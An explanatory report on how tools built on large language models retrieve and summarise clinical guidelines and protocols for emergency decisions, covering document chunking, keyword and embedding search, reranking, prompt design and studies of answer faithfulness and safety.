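# Large language models for summarising clinical guidance in emergency decisions

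## Emergency guidance and the models that summarise it

Doctors, nurses and paramedics who treat emergencies work under a large body of written guidance, most of it too long to read while a patient waits. Software companies, hospitals and researchers now build tools that take a clinician's question in ordinary language, search the guidance and use a large language model (LLM) to write a short answer. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. These tools can save a clinician a long search, but they can also omit a warning, misstate a dose or summarise guidance meant for a different kind of patient, and the clinician may have very little time to notice the error.

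The guidance takes two main forms. A clinical guideline is a document of recommendations for managing a condition, based on evidence and expert agreement. A protocol is a local, often binding, set of instructions for what staff of a given grade do in a given situation. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *Definition of Healthcare Decision-Making Support Tools* (2026) gives the Scottish asthma guideline as an example of the first and an intensive care unit's sepsis plan as an example of the second. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Types of Key Documents* warns staff to write protocols with caution, because a court may examine whether a clinician followed one exactly. Guidelines leave clinicians more discretion. Baker (2017), a director at the body that writes most of England's national guidelines, stated in *Guidelines, not tramlines* that its guidance is not mandatory.

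### From national guideline to local protocol

That body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Its manual (NICE, 2014, last updated in October 2025) describes a process that starts with a scope and a committee, continues with an evidence search and review and an economic evaluation, and ends with a draft that outside organisations comment on before publication. The committee writes "offer" when the evidence of benefit is clear and strong, and "consider" when the benefit is less certain. A summary that swaps one for the other changes the recommendation, even if every drug and dose in it is correct.

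Each hospital then decides what to do with the result. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Policy for the Management of NICE Guidance* (2022) gives a named lead in each specialty ten weeks to compare each recommendation in a new guideline with what the hospital does and assess the risk of not changing. The trust may decline a recommendation because it lacks the money or its specialists disagree, as long as the lead records the reasons. Two neighbouring hospitals can therefore treat the same condition differently within the rules.

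NICE also leaves some gaps in its guidance on purpose. Some patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which doctors sometimes start through an ordinary drip in the arm. For that case, NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* tells doctors to follow local policy on the choice of drug, dose, concentration and monitoring. A tool that searches only NICE guidelines therefore cannot find the correct dose, and any dose it gives comes from another source.

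In the UK, the Joint Royal Colleges Ambulance Liaison Committee (JRCALC) writes the guidelines that paramedics use. JRCALC's *Guideline development process* (2023) lists what can prompt a revision: a new NICE guideline, a change in resuscitation guidance, a serious incident or a coroner's report. An expert group drafts the text, the committee reviews it and the national group of ambulance medical directors signs it off, ideally within three months. Individual ambulance trusts then decide whether to adopt it. Paramedics read the guidelines in apps that, according to JRCALC, work without a phone signal, whereas a tool that sends each question to a model in a remote data centre needs a connection.

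In the United States, guidance goes through an extra stage. The National Association of State EMS Officials (NASEMSO) maintains the *National Model EMS Clinical Guidelines* (2022) for states and local emergency medical services (EMS) to build on. North Dakota adapted them to the state's rules on what each grade of staff may do and published the result as an editable document. North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Model EMS Treatment Guidelines (Not Mandatory)* (2024) requires an agency's medical director to modify the text before any crew uses it, because it includes drugs and procedures that the director may not want to authorise and leaves some treatments for local practice to define. Local rules also change often. Montgomery County's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a running list from Maryland, shows nine new ambulance notices for 2025, including two on a single day in December, one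 of which was about vasopressor infusions.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) downloaded all 2,164 documents that NICE had in force in July 2025 and kept the 300 that were full guidelines. These averaged 9,611 words. At 250 words a minute, one average guideline takes about 38 minutes to read and the whole set about 190 hours. That total overstates what an emergency doctor needs to read, because many of the 300 have little to do with emergencies. But it also excludes local protocols, which are often the ones doctors must follow.

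### Seconds, minutes and hours

In resuscitation, when a heart has stopped or blood pressure is collapsing, staff have seconds to minutes to act. AHRQ (2013), the US agency for healthcare research, gives calling for help within one minute of an abnormal heart rhythm as a typical example of a life-saving step. Nobody can type a question, read a paragraph and open its source in that minute, so text can help only if it is already in front of the team.

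An ambulance crew usually has only minutes to decide what to do. For an adult with a suspected infection, NICE asks crews to consider a time-critical transfer and a warning call to the hospital if the patient's NEWS2 score, a sum of points for abnormal vital signs, is 5 or more on consecutive measurements. NICE also tells them to take account of local protocols on what their grade may do, transfer agreements with hospitals and any end-of-life plan. The crew may have to make these decisions without a doctor. The Vermont Department of Health (2025) tells its crews that protocols exist partly so that they can start certain treatments without speaking to a physician first. In those cases, there would be one fewer chance to catch a wrong answer from a tool.

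Decisions in an emergency department or on an acute ward can take up to several hours. In sepsis, a patient with a NEWS2 score of 7 or above should get antibiotics within one hour. For a score of 5 or 6, NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a draft update that keeps the existing time limits, lets a clinician consider waiting up to three hours. At low risk, the limit is six hours. NICE wants doctors to use the delay to look for a more specific diagnosis. A doctor with three hours can also read the guideline passage behind a summary and ask a colleague about it.

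These settings overlap in practice. Roughly 15% of patients who come to an emergency department need immediate or urgent treatment (Dryver, Forberg and colleagues, 2021, *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department*). A doctor may have an hour to think about one patient and a minute for the next, and use the same tool on the same phone for both.

### What prepared guidance does in a crisis

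Written guidance prepared in advance can help even when there are only minutes to act. The best-known evidence is a trial of crisis checklists, each a short list of steps for one emergency, that Arriaga and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. The researchers wrote twelve checklists, revised them with clinicians and experts from other high-risk industries, and had a graphic designer lay them out for reading under stress. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals then managed simulated crises such as cardiac arrest, severe allergic reaction and massive bleeding. Each team had the checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Three physicians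 scored recordings of the teams on 47 key steps taken from evidence-based guidelines.

Teams missed 23% of the steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. After adjustment for hospital, scenario and learning over the day, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42), and all 17 teams did better with the checklists. The study took place in a simulator, included few surgeons, and used missed steps as a stand-in for harm to patients, but an effect of that size in every team is unlikely to be due to chance.

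Dryver and colleagues ran a similar trial in a more realistic setting, the resuscitation rooms of four Swedish emergency departments, with the staff on shift. Forty-one teams went through 76 simulations of eight crises, including septic shock, poisoning and prolonged seizures. The median team carried out 38.8% of the indicated treatments within 15 minutes without a checklist and 85.7% with one. Teams without checklists could use pocketbooks and the internet, so access to information alone does not explain the gap. Nearly all teams, with or without a checklist, ordered the standard first treatment. Teams that reached the 15-minute limit were by then working on the less familiar treatments that follow it.

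In the Swedish trial, staff heard the diagnosis, or something close to it, before they began, and the investigator put the right checklist on the screen. The trial therefore measured the value of good guidance once someone has found it. An LLM that answers questions would have to find the guidance itself, from a description typed by someone in a hurry, and then write the text on the spot. Specialists and senior nurses had also reviewed the checklists, which gave each drug's dose and where that department kept it, whereas nobody would have reviewed an LLM's answer before staff read it.

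A well-written checklist was not always enough either. Some participants in the Boston trial started with the checklist but put it down partway through the crisis, and teams asked who should read it aloud and when to use it. Gawande and colleagues concluded that leaving checklists in operating rooms might not get anyone to use them, and their later work at three sites included training in simulated crises. Software provided in the same way might also go unused.

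### Answering from memory and answering from documents

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Further training gets it to respond to a question with an answer instead of, for example, more questions. The model generates a reply by calculating which piece of text is likely to come next, adding one and repeating the calculation with that piece included, a process that doesn't involve looking anything up.

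An LLM given only a clinician's question, with no search, answers from its weights, which is often called answering from memory. The weights reflect a mixture of current guidelines, withdrawn ones, textbooks from several countries and other sources, and the model has no reliable record of which statement came from where. They also contain nothing published after the training data was collected. NICE published its current sepsis guideline for adults in November 2025 and by June 2026 had a draft update out for comment, which would add a blood test called procalcitonin to the tests that doctors consider. A model trained before the draft came out has no trace of the proposed change. Even a highly capable model's training data will not normally include a protocol kept on a hospital's internal network.

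The alternative is to put the relevant text into the prompt along with the question and instruct the model to answer from it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a store of guideline passages, each usually a few hundred words long, and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model still predicts one piece of text after another, but its input now includes the guideline's wording, and a reader can compare the answer with the passage. Staff can update such a system by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

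Lewis and colleagues measured the difference on 70 questions about NICE guidelines, using faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. For o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, faithfulness rose by 64.7 percentage points to 99.5% when the system supplied the passages. A clinician could not have confirmed most of the claims the model made from memory by checking those passages, though the unsupported claims may still have been true. A faithful answer can also be wrong if, for example, the search retrieves a passage about children for a question about an adult.

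### The tools in use in 2026

The main kinds of tool that clinicians consult in 2026 include general chatbots and medical search tools. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer from their training data, a web search or a document the user pastes in. Some hospital staff use them without their employer's approval. Medical search tools draw on journals and guidelines and cite them. The best known is OpenEvidence, which is free to health professionals. In May 2026 the company reported that more than 40% of US physicians used it on an average day. Accuracy tests of these tools have given conflicting results.

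The third kind is an assistant confined to one organisation's protocols. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospitals that searches the hospital's own guidelines and displays their wording unchanged. Its developers tested it on only six short documents. Ambulance services could easily add such an assistant to the protocol apps that many crews already carry. In *Adoption and Longitudinal Usage of a Mobile Protocol and Decision Support Application*, Hahm, Toy and colleagues studied how staff in a large American service took up one such app.

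Professional societies have begun to supply their guidance directly to medical search tools. On 15 December 2025 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) announced an agreement to put its clinical policies (its guidelines for emergency care) and educational material into OpenEvidence. ACEP (2025) expects this to support the bedside decisions of tens of thousands of emergency physicians. Its notice includes no figures on the accuracy of the answers. The American College of Cardiology (2025) had announced a partnership with OpenEvidence five weeks earlier. In March 2026 ACEP (2026) made a similar agreement with a competitor, Vera Health, whose answers now show ACEP guidelines with the college's branding and a source attribution.

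Agreements like these should make it more likely that emergency physicians get answers based on their specialty's own current guidance. But the branding may lead readers to attribute the whole answer to ACEP, when a model wrote the summary of ACEP's material. Because that material is national, a doctor who asks about a vasopressor infusion could also get a well-sourced answer that differs from the hospital's protocol, with nothing on the screen to show the difference.

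## Finding the right passage

A tool's answer depends on the text that its search puts into the prompt, whether the tool holds national guidelines, local protocols or both. If the search misses the right passage, the model may receive nothing useful, or a plausible passage about something else. Much of the result depends on how developers turn guideline files into a searchable store, before anyone asks a question.

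### From guideline file to stored passage

NICE supplies its guidelines as XML, a format in which tags mark every heading, list and table. Lewis and colleagues converted the files to Markdown, a plainer text format that keeps those features. Hospital protocols are often PDFs, which may record where each character sits on the page but not which line is a heading. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) extracted the text of English hospital guidelines with a standard conversion program, then by hand removed tables of contents and corrected formatting errors.

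Losing small details at this stage can change the meaning. One NICE recommendation on thyroid tests lists adults with suspected pituitary disease, then children, then adds a line for both groups about what to measure if a hormone level is low. A model that Lewis and colleagues used to grade answers applied that line only to children and marked down a correct answer, an error they attributed to the indentation.

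Tables cause more trouble. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) warns that splitting a document can break its tables apart. A dosing table row without its column headings no longer shows whether a number means milligrams or millilitres. Ive and colleagues left out tables and flowcharts. One of their system's answers, on when a patient with a kidney stone can go home, lacked the criteria for the stone's size and position, which the hospital kept in a separate table. Many emergency protocols consist mainly of a flowchart, so a text-only system could lose most of their content.

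Software then divides the clean text into passages, measuring their length in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model processes as a unit, and 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Lewis and colleagues first cut each guideline at its main headings and subheadings. They cut pieces longer than 600 tokens again at a lower heading or a paragraph break, and let neighbouring pieces overlap by 50 tokens so that text near the cut kept some of its context. They merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour. The 300 guidelines became 10,195 passages, averaging roughly 280 words each.

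The thresholds are a compromise, because a very long passage covers several subjects and matches none of them well, while a very short one can lose the condition that governs it. For example, a dose separated from the heading "Children under 5" looks as though it applies to anyone. Some developers ignore headings and cut the text at a fixed length. *Graph-Aware Late Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedical Literature* (2026) cites a clinical study in which passages with adaptive boundaries gave 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for fixed-size passages. This is a single second-hand result, and the gap may well be smaller elsewhere.

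In the last step, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The best model Lewis and colleagues tested, Voyage-3-Large, produces 2,048 numbers per passage. The system stores these in a database alongside the passage's text and details. It needs to repeat this only if NICE changes the passage's wording.

Clinicians' questions do not look much like guideline text, so Ive and colleagues had a model write, for each section, a short question that the section would answer. They then embedded the question together with the section. With one embedding model, the retrieved sections then contained 79% of the medical terms in the reference answers, up from 61%. The share rose slightly with a second embedding model but fell from 82% to 76% with a third. Developers would need to test this technique with their own embedding model before relying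 on it.

### Searching by word and by meaning

The usual method of keyword search is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Each word in the question adds this amount to the passage's score:

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length of all passages. Developers choose k₁, which limits the effect of repetition, and b, which sets how much long passages lose. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight for rarity. If n of the N passages contain the word, then

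IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

In a store of 10,195 passages, a word found in 10 of them has a weight of 6.9 and a word found in 5,000 has a weight of 0.7, so a rare drug name counts almost ten times as much as a very common word. Each further occurrence of a word in a passage adds less than the one before. With k₁ at a typical value of 1.2, ten occurrences in a passage of average length add just under twice as much as one.

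Exact matching suits medicine because many questions depend on a rare term. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives drug names, gene identifiers and anatomical abbreviations as examples. But BM25 does not match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction", and a doctor who types "MI" will get a match only where the guideline uses that abbreviation.

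Embedding search can make that connection. The system turns the question into a list of numbers, using the same model that embedded the passages. It then compares the question's list with each passage's by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Lewis and colleagues scaled every list so that the squares of its numbers add up to one. The dot product then lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For the same question and a passage at (−0.6, 0.8), it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

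A high score does not mean that the passage fits the patient. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether to consider dissolving a clot through a catheter in a patient who has had symptoms of a deep vein thrombosis for a month. In this example, the NICE recommendation on the treatment scores 0.95 and a recommendation on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. The search has found the right text, but the model or the clinician still has to identify that the recommendation does not apply to this patient, because it covers only people whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days.

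### Combining the two and reranking

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They cannot simply add the scores, because a BM25 score has no fixed maximum while a dot product here never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists. A passage's fused score is the sum, over the search methods, of

w / (k + rank)

where w is the weight given to the method and k is a constant, often 60. Suppose both methods have a weight of 1. A passage that one method ranks 1st and the other 8th scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311. A passage that both rank 3rd scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 and wins. With k = 1 the result would be the other way round, 0.61 against 0.50. A large k rewards agreement between the methods, and a small one rewards a top place in either.

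Rewarding agreement can lower the rank of the right passage when only one method finds it. For example, in response to a question about an unusual antidote, BM25 might match the name and rank the right passage 1st, while embedding search ranks it 200th. Its fused score is 0.0202, so it ranks below a passage that both methods place 30th, which scores 0.0222. Developers can adjust the balance by weighting the methods differently. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives embedding search a weight of 0.6 and BM25 a weight of 0.4.

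A reranker can correct some of these errors. This model reads the question and one passage together, as a single text, and estimates how well the passage answers the question. An embedding of a passage is computed before the question is known, whereas a reranker can compare each word of the passage with the words of the question. The reranker is much slower because it needs a separate calculation for every pair. Scoring all the NICE passages against all the test questions would have taken about 80 million calculations, so Lewis and colleagues reranked only the top 15 passages for each question. If the right passage was not among those 15, the reranker could not recover it.

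### The NICE retrieval test

Lewis and colleagues ran 7,901 questions against the 10,195 passages. Each question had one correct passage, and they recorded where each method placed it.

| Search method | Correct passage first | In the top five | In the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 alone | 48.2% | 80.6% | 88.7% |
| Best embedding model alone | 71.8% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Both, with fusion | 69.9% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
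| Both, with fusion and reranking | 81.0% | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Fusion with reranking put the correct passage first in 81% of queries and in the top ten in 99.1%. BM25 keyword search alone put it first in 48.2%. Fusion without reranking put the correct passage first slightly less often than embedding search alone, so the improvement came from the reranker. Lewis and colleagues did not rerank the results of embedding search alone, so it is unclear whether keyword search added anything.

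Keyword search can work about as well as embedding search. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that guidelines do not cover, giving them published reports to draw on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77.0 with a report found by BM25, a keyword method, and 76.8 with one found by an embedding model. Both scores were well below the 89.8 it achieved with the correct report.

The NICE system gives the answering model the top ten passages, so the 99.1% matters more than the 81%. At that rate, the search failed on only about 70 of the 7,901 questions. But GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote those questions. It received one passage at a time and was told to write a question that a health professional or patient might use to find it. This makes the task easier than a clinician's in several ways.

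The model wrote each question with the passage in front of it, so the question probably shared the passage's subject and much of its vocabulary, and the answer was certain to be in the store. A clinician's question may have no answer there. If a doctor asked for the vasopressor dose that NICE leaves to local policy, the search would still return ten passages, because it ranks whatever is in the store. Lewis and colleagues did not thoroughly test questions whose answers are not in the guidelines.

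Each test question also needed only one passage. For a pregnant patient with sepsis and failing kidneys, a doctor may need one passage on sepsis, another on pregnancy and a third on adjusting doses, possibly from three guidelines. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each passage, independently of the others, it has only a 73% chance of finding all three. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that real questions often draw on several sources, and they call for tests that include such questions.

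They also found that when the search did badly, the question was usually too vague. Someone typing in a hurry may well write "still hypotensive after fluids", which could concern sepsis, bleeding or an allergic reaction. Studies outside medicine have found similar differences between real and generated questions. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), people's search queries tended to be shorter than model-written ones. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found that queries written entirely by a model were too specific and too formal. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), users looking for class schedules and exam deadlines often typed a single phrase.

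Short questions are not always harder. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a live system in which real queries averaged seven words and were typically a key phrase that BM25 matched directly to the right article. Simple search did better on these queries than tests with longer, generated ones had suggested. The NICE test may also be too strict, because it counts only the passage that the question came from, even if another passage answers the question equally well. The 99.1% is still probably closer to a best case than to what a busy emergency department would get. Only a test with clinicians' own questions could show how much lower the real figure would be.

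### Choosing one guideline first

A system can choose a whole guideline and work within it instead of searching thousands of passages. Ive and colleagues gave a model a list of guideline topics and had it pick exactly one. They argue that clinicians work this way too, and that a question on an acute ward usually concerns one main problem. Many acute conditions, such as a dangerously high potassium level, have a standard protocol whatever else is wrong with the patient. Exceptions for groups such as people with kidney disease usually have their own section in the same document.

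Ive and colleagues did not report how often the model chose the right guideline. Their other results suggest that it seldom chose the wrong one. Clinicians rated only 4 of 96 answers irrelevant, and they would probably have given that rating to an answer from the wrong guideline. But the model had only about 25 guidelines to choose from, while the NICE collection has 300.

Emergency patients often arrive without a diagnosis, which makes the right passage much harder to find. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used models to generate 3,200 patient scenarios from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work with a long article on each condition. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then chose up to five articles for each scenario from a list of 354 titles. It chose the right article in 97.3% of scenarios about treatment,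 where the condition is usually known or suspected, but in 56.1% of scenarios about the possible diagnosis. The strongest models still did well on the diagnostic scenarios, which they could largely answer from memory, but a clinician cannot check such answers against the retrieved articles.

Ambulance crews have even less to go on at the start of a call. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (Gunawardena, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used US ambulance records from 2024 to test how early software could identify which of 82 protocols the crew had recorded. With only the dispatch information, the best predictor ranked the recorded protocol first in 20.7% of cases and in the top three in 38.3%. When the findings at the scene, the vital signs and the crew's impression were added, those figures rose to 59.3% and 79.8%. The two language models tested,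 both fairly small, did worse than the purpose-built predictors at every stage.

The test set weighted rare and common protocols equally, so accuracy on an ordinary shift could be different. Even so, a tool that picked one protocol at dispatch would very often pick the wrong one, and every later search would then be in the wrong document. A safer design would offer several protocols and repeat the search as information arrives. Better still, the crew can name the protocol themselves, since they have seen the patient.

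A model can do worse with a whole document than with only the relevant section, even when the document is the right one. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a grading model to measure how often Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote plans that followed the guidance. The grading model had agreed exactly with physicians on 178 of 200 plans. With no reference text, 83.1% of Gemini's plans followed the guidance. This rose to 88.9% with full articles that Gemini chose and 91.3% with condensed sections that it chose. When the researchers supplied the correct article, the figure was 92.4%, and when they supplied only the relevant section, it was 96.2%.

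The difference in results between the short section and the full article has been attributed to competing branches, since a full article covers many kinds of patient. In one scenario, a patient with back pain and new weakness in the foot needed an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given the short section, but usually delayed it when given the whole article, applying a rule meant for uncomplicated back pain.

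Short sections can leave out guidance the model needs. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model ordered the right tests but omitted the antibiotics, which were in a section it had not received. The comparison also favours the short sections somewhat, because the researchers had generated the scenarios from those same condensed texts. Choosing documents adds a step before the answer begins, and Bergamaschi and colleagues did not report how long it took.

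### Giving the model every document

A long-context model can accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so developers can sometimes skip the search and put every document into the prompt. The NICE collection is too large for this, because its 300 guidelines contain about 2.9 million words, or nearly 4 million tokens, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's most advanced model in mid-2026, accepts 1.05 million. The hospital guidelines that Ive and colleagues used contain only 18,578 words, which many models could fit in the prompt.

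Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared the two approaches, though with safety manuals for factory machines. They asked two small OpenAI models 162 questions about three machines. The models' answers were correct 73.1% of the time with all the manuals in the prompt and 65.4% of the time with embedding search. Some of the reference answers assumed information that the manuals did not contain, which affected both approaches equally.

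Processing all that text did not make the answers slower. The median response took 2.82 seconds with the full manuals and 4.00 seconds with embedding search, and the difference in average times was not statistically significant. Hamilton and colleagues suggest this may be because searching takes time and the model can reuse earlier processing when the same text recurs. The full manuals cost about 26 times as much per question, because each prompt contained about 248,000 tokens instead of 8,400. The NICE system took 5 to 10 seconds on average and cost about 1.5 US cents per question. Any of these times would suit a crew with several minutes to decide, but the slowest responses in the factory test took 50 seconds with embedding search and a minute with the full manuals, which could be a serious delay for a deteriorating patient.

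Medical studies disagree on whether it is more accurate to search for relevant passages or to give the model the full text. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) used patients' records instead of guidelines, and found that combined keyword and embedding search with reranking beat giving the model every note. Giving it every note still worked better for questions about how a patient's condition had changed.

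Ive and colleagues found that narrowing a guideline with an embedding search before giving it to a model helped with one set of guidelines and hurt with another. Models selected relevant lines from either the whole guideline or the sections the search had picked out, and were scored on the share of medical terms in the reference answer that appeared in their selection. On NICE guidelines, the search cut the text from about 5,000 words to 835, and the share fell from 85–94%, depending on the model, to about 72%. On cancer guidelines from a hospital trust in Somerset, the share rose from 55% to 63%. The search evidently discarded text needed to answer the NICE questions, while in Somerset it seems mainly to have removed text that distracted the models.

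A developer therefore has to test both search and whole-document prompts on the documents the tool will use. Hamilton and colleagues propose using search by default and supplying whole documents when the search results look weak or the answer draws on several sections. An emergency department with a few dozen short protocols could include all of them in every prompt so that no passage is left out, but the model would still have to pick the right lines from among instructions for other patients.

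## Writing an answer from the passages

The language model's prompt contains standing instructions as well as the question and the passages. Good instructions make the answer much more likely to match the guideline but cannot guarantee it.

### What the model receives

Lewis and colleagues published the full prompt for their NICE system. The first part, the system prompt, is the same for every question. It describes the model as a medical assistant that must use only information in the supplied guideline passages, keep the answer concise and reproduce any relevant table with its structure intact. The model should include web links from the passages but never make one up. If the passages contain nothing relevant, it should reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." Some short examples follow, and the system prompt ends by repeating that the model must keep to the rules. The second part,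 the user prompt, contains the question and the ten passages, which total about 2,800 words at their average length.

Most of these rules address a specific failure. If a model turns a dosing table into sentences, it can attach a dose to the wrong weight band. Links let a clinician open the source. The fixed reply gives the model something to write when none of the ten passages is relevant.

The fixed reply does not cover cases where the retrieved passages are relevant but lack the answer. For example, NICE leaves the vasopressor dose to local policy, so a question about the dose should retrieve NICE's advice on vasopressors in sepsis but no dose. Only the general rule against adding information then discourages the model from supplying a dose it learned in training.

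Lewis and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, so at zero the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o4-mini, did not offer this setting.

### Why instructions do not bind the model

An instruction in a prompt is text in the model's input, and unlike a rule in ordinary software, it cannot make an action impossible. Training has made the model far more likely to follow instructions, but what it learned about medicine can still affect the answer.

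Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how often models follow a document that contradicts their learned knowledge. The test used 450 general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with a sentence giving a false answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model answered before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a dose and then pastes in the hospital's protocol creates a similar situation, so starting a new conversation that begins with the protocol would be safer.

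In the second condition, all five models kept to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, accepted the false sentence for 84.6% of the least-known subjects and 53.8% of the best-known. The experiment did not test drug doses, but a standard national dose probably appears many times in a model's training data, so models may be most likely to override a local protocol when it departs from that dose.

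Changing the instruction had a large effect. When told to answer only from the document, the models followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The first result is reassuring for a guideline tool, because its prompt and passages both steer the model towards the document.

The harder case is a document without the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 open-weight models (which anyone can download) each question with two versions of a text. One version contained the key information. In the other, the researchers had altered that information so the text no longer supported an answer. A model that kept to the text would answer in the first case and decline in the second. Most models answered too often. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0%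 of the questions it should have declined, and declined 7.5% of those it could have answered. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests the models had drawn on memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from Alibaba's Qwen family with and without reasoning before answering, and ten gave more unsupported answers when they reasoned. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6%. Further training did not remove the problem. Training on more examples of answering led to more unsupported answers, while training on more examples of declining led models to decline questions that the text did answer. In an emergency, a system that wrongly reports "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" could leave a clinician searching by hand for a passage the system already had.

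These were general questions, and the models were smaller than the best commercial ones. A small medical test had a similar result. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers altered 49 medical questions and gave them to a model that could decline to answer. Annotators judged that a clinician would have deferred, asked for more information or ordered tests in 38 cases, but the model declined only 5 of those.

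Developers who need a firm rule have to enforce it in the software around the model. For example, the software can withhold the answer when no passage scores above a set threshold, or it can display the guideline's own wording instead of text written by the model.

### What faithfulness measures

*Ragas* (2023), the paper behind the software that Lewis and colleagues used, expresses faithfulness as a fraction:

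faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

A language model does the counting. It first splits the answer into short statements, and then judges whether each one follows from the passages.

Suppose a doctor asks how soon an adult with suspected sepsis needs antibiotics. The answer gives three time limits: one hour for a NEWS2 score of 7 or more, three hours for a score of 5 or 6, and six hours at low risk. It also gives a starting dose for a vasopressor. The passages support the time limits but contain no dose, so three of the four claims are supported and faithfulness is 75%.

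The dose may still be correct if it happens to match the hospital's protocol. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), models judged the risk of bias in medical research. The documents explicitly supported only 64.3% of GPT-5's judgements on average, but some of the unsupported judgements agreed with those of human assessors. An answer can also be faithful to a guideline and still be wrong, because the guideline itself contains an error.

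Faithfulness also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer that gave only the six-hour limit would be 100% faithful, but it could seriously harm the patient if their score was 8. To judge completeness, someone has to decide what a full answer contains, based on everything in the guidance that bears on the question. Safety has to be judged separately, by considering whether a clinician who followed the answer could harm the patient. Leaving out an allergy warning can kill a patient, while leaving out a detail about follow-up appointments may not matter much in an emergency.

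The score also treats all claims alike. One wrong dose lowers it to 75% in an answer with four claims but only to 95% in an answer with twenty, so a long answer can score highly despite a dangerous error.

### How clinicians rated the NICE system's answers

Lewis and colleagues tested the writing stage on 70 questions, each with a reference answer from a single NICE guideline. GPT-4.1-Mini graded the answers for faithfulness. Five models, including the small GPT-4.1-Nano, scored between 98.3% and 99.5% when they received passages and between 34.8% and 59.6% when they did not. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.3% when it could search NICE's website, compared with 99.1% when it received the ten passages.

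Seven NHS clinicians, from specialties including emergency medicine, general practice and surgery, then rated the answers from two of the models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. They gave each answer one point if it was complete, half a point if partial and none if wrong, and separately marked it safe or unsafe.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness (graded by a model) | 99.5% | 99.3% |
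| Accuracy (share of possible points) | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| Partial answers per clinician, out of 70 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answers per clinician, out of 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe answers per clinician, out of 70 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model with 99.5% faithfulness, the highest score in the study, had three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1. Most of the unsafe answers left out key details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, but contained no invented information. According to the grader, the ten passages contained all the information needed for every question. If that is right, the models left out details they had been given, and a better search would not have helped. The instruction to be concise may have contributed, but Lewis and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without it.

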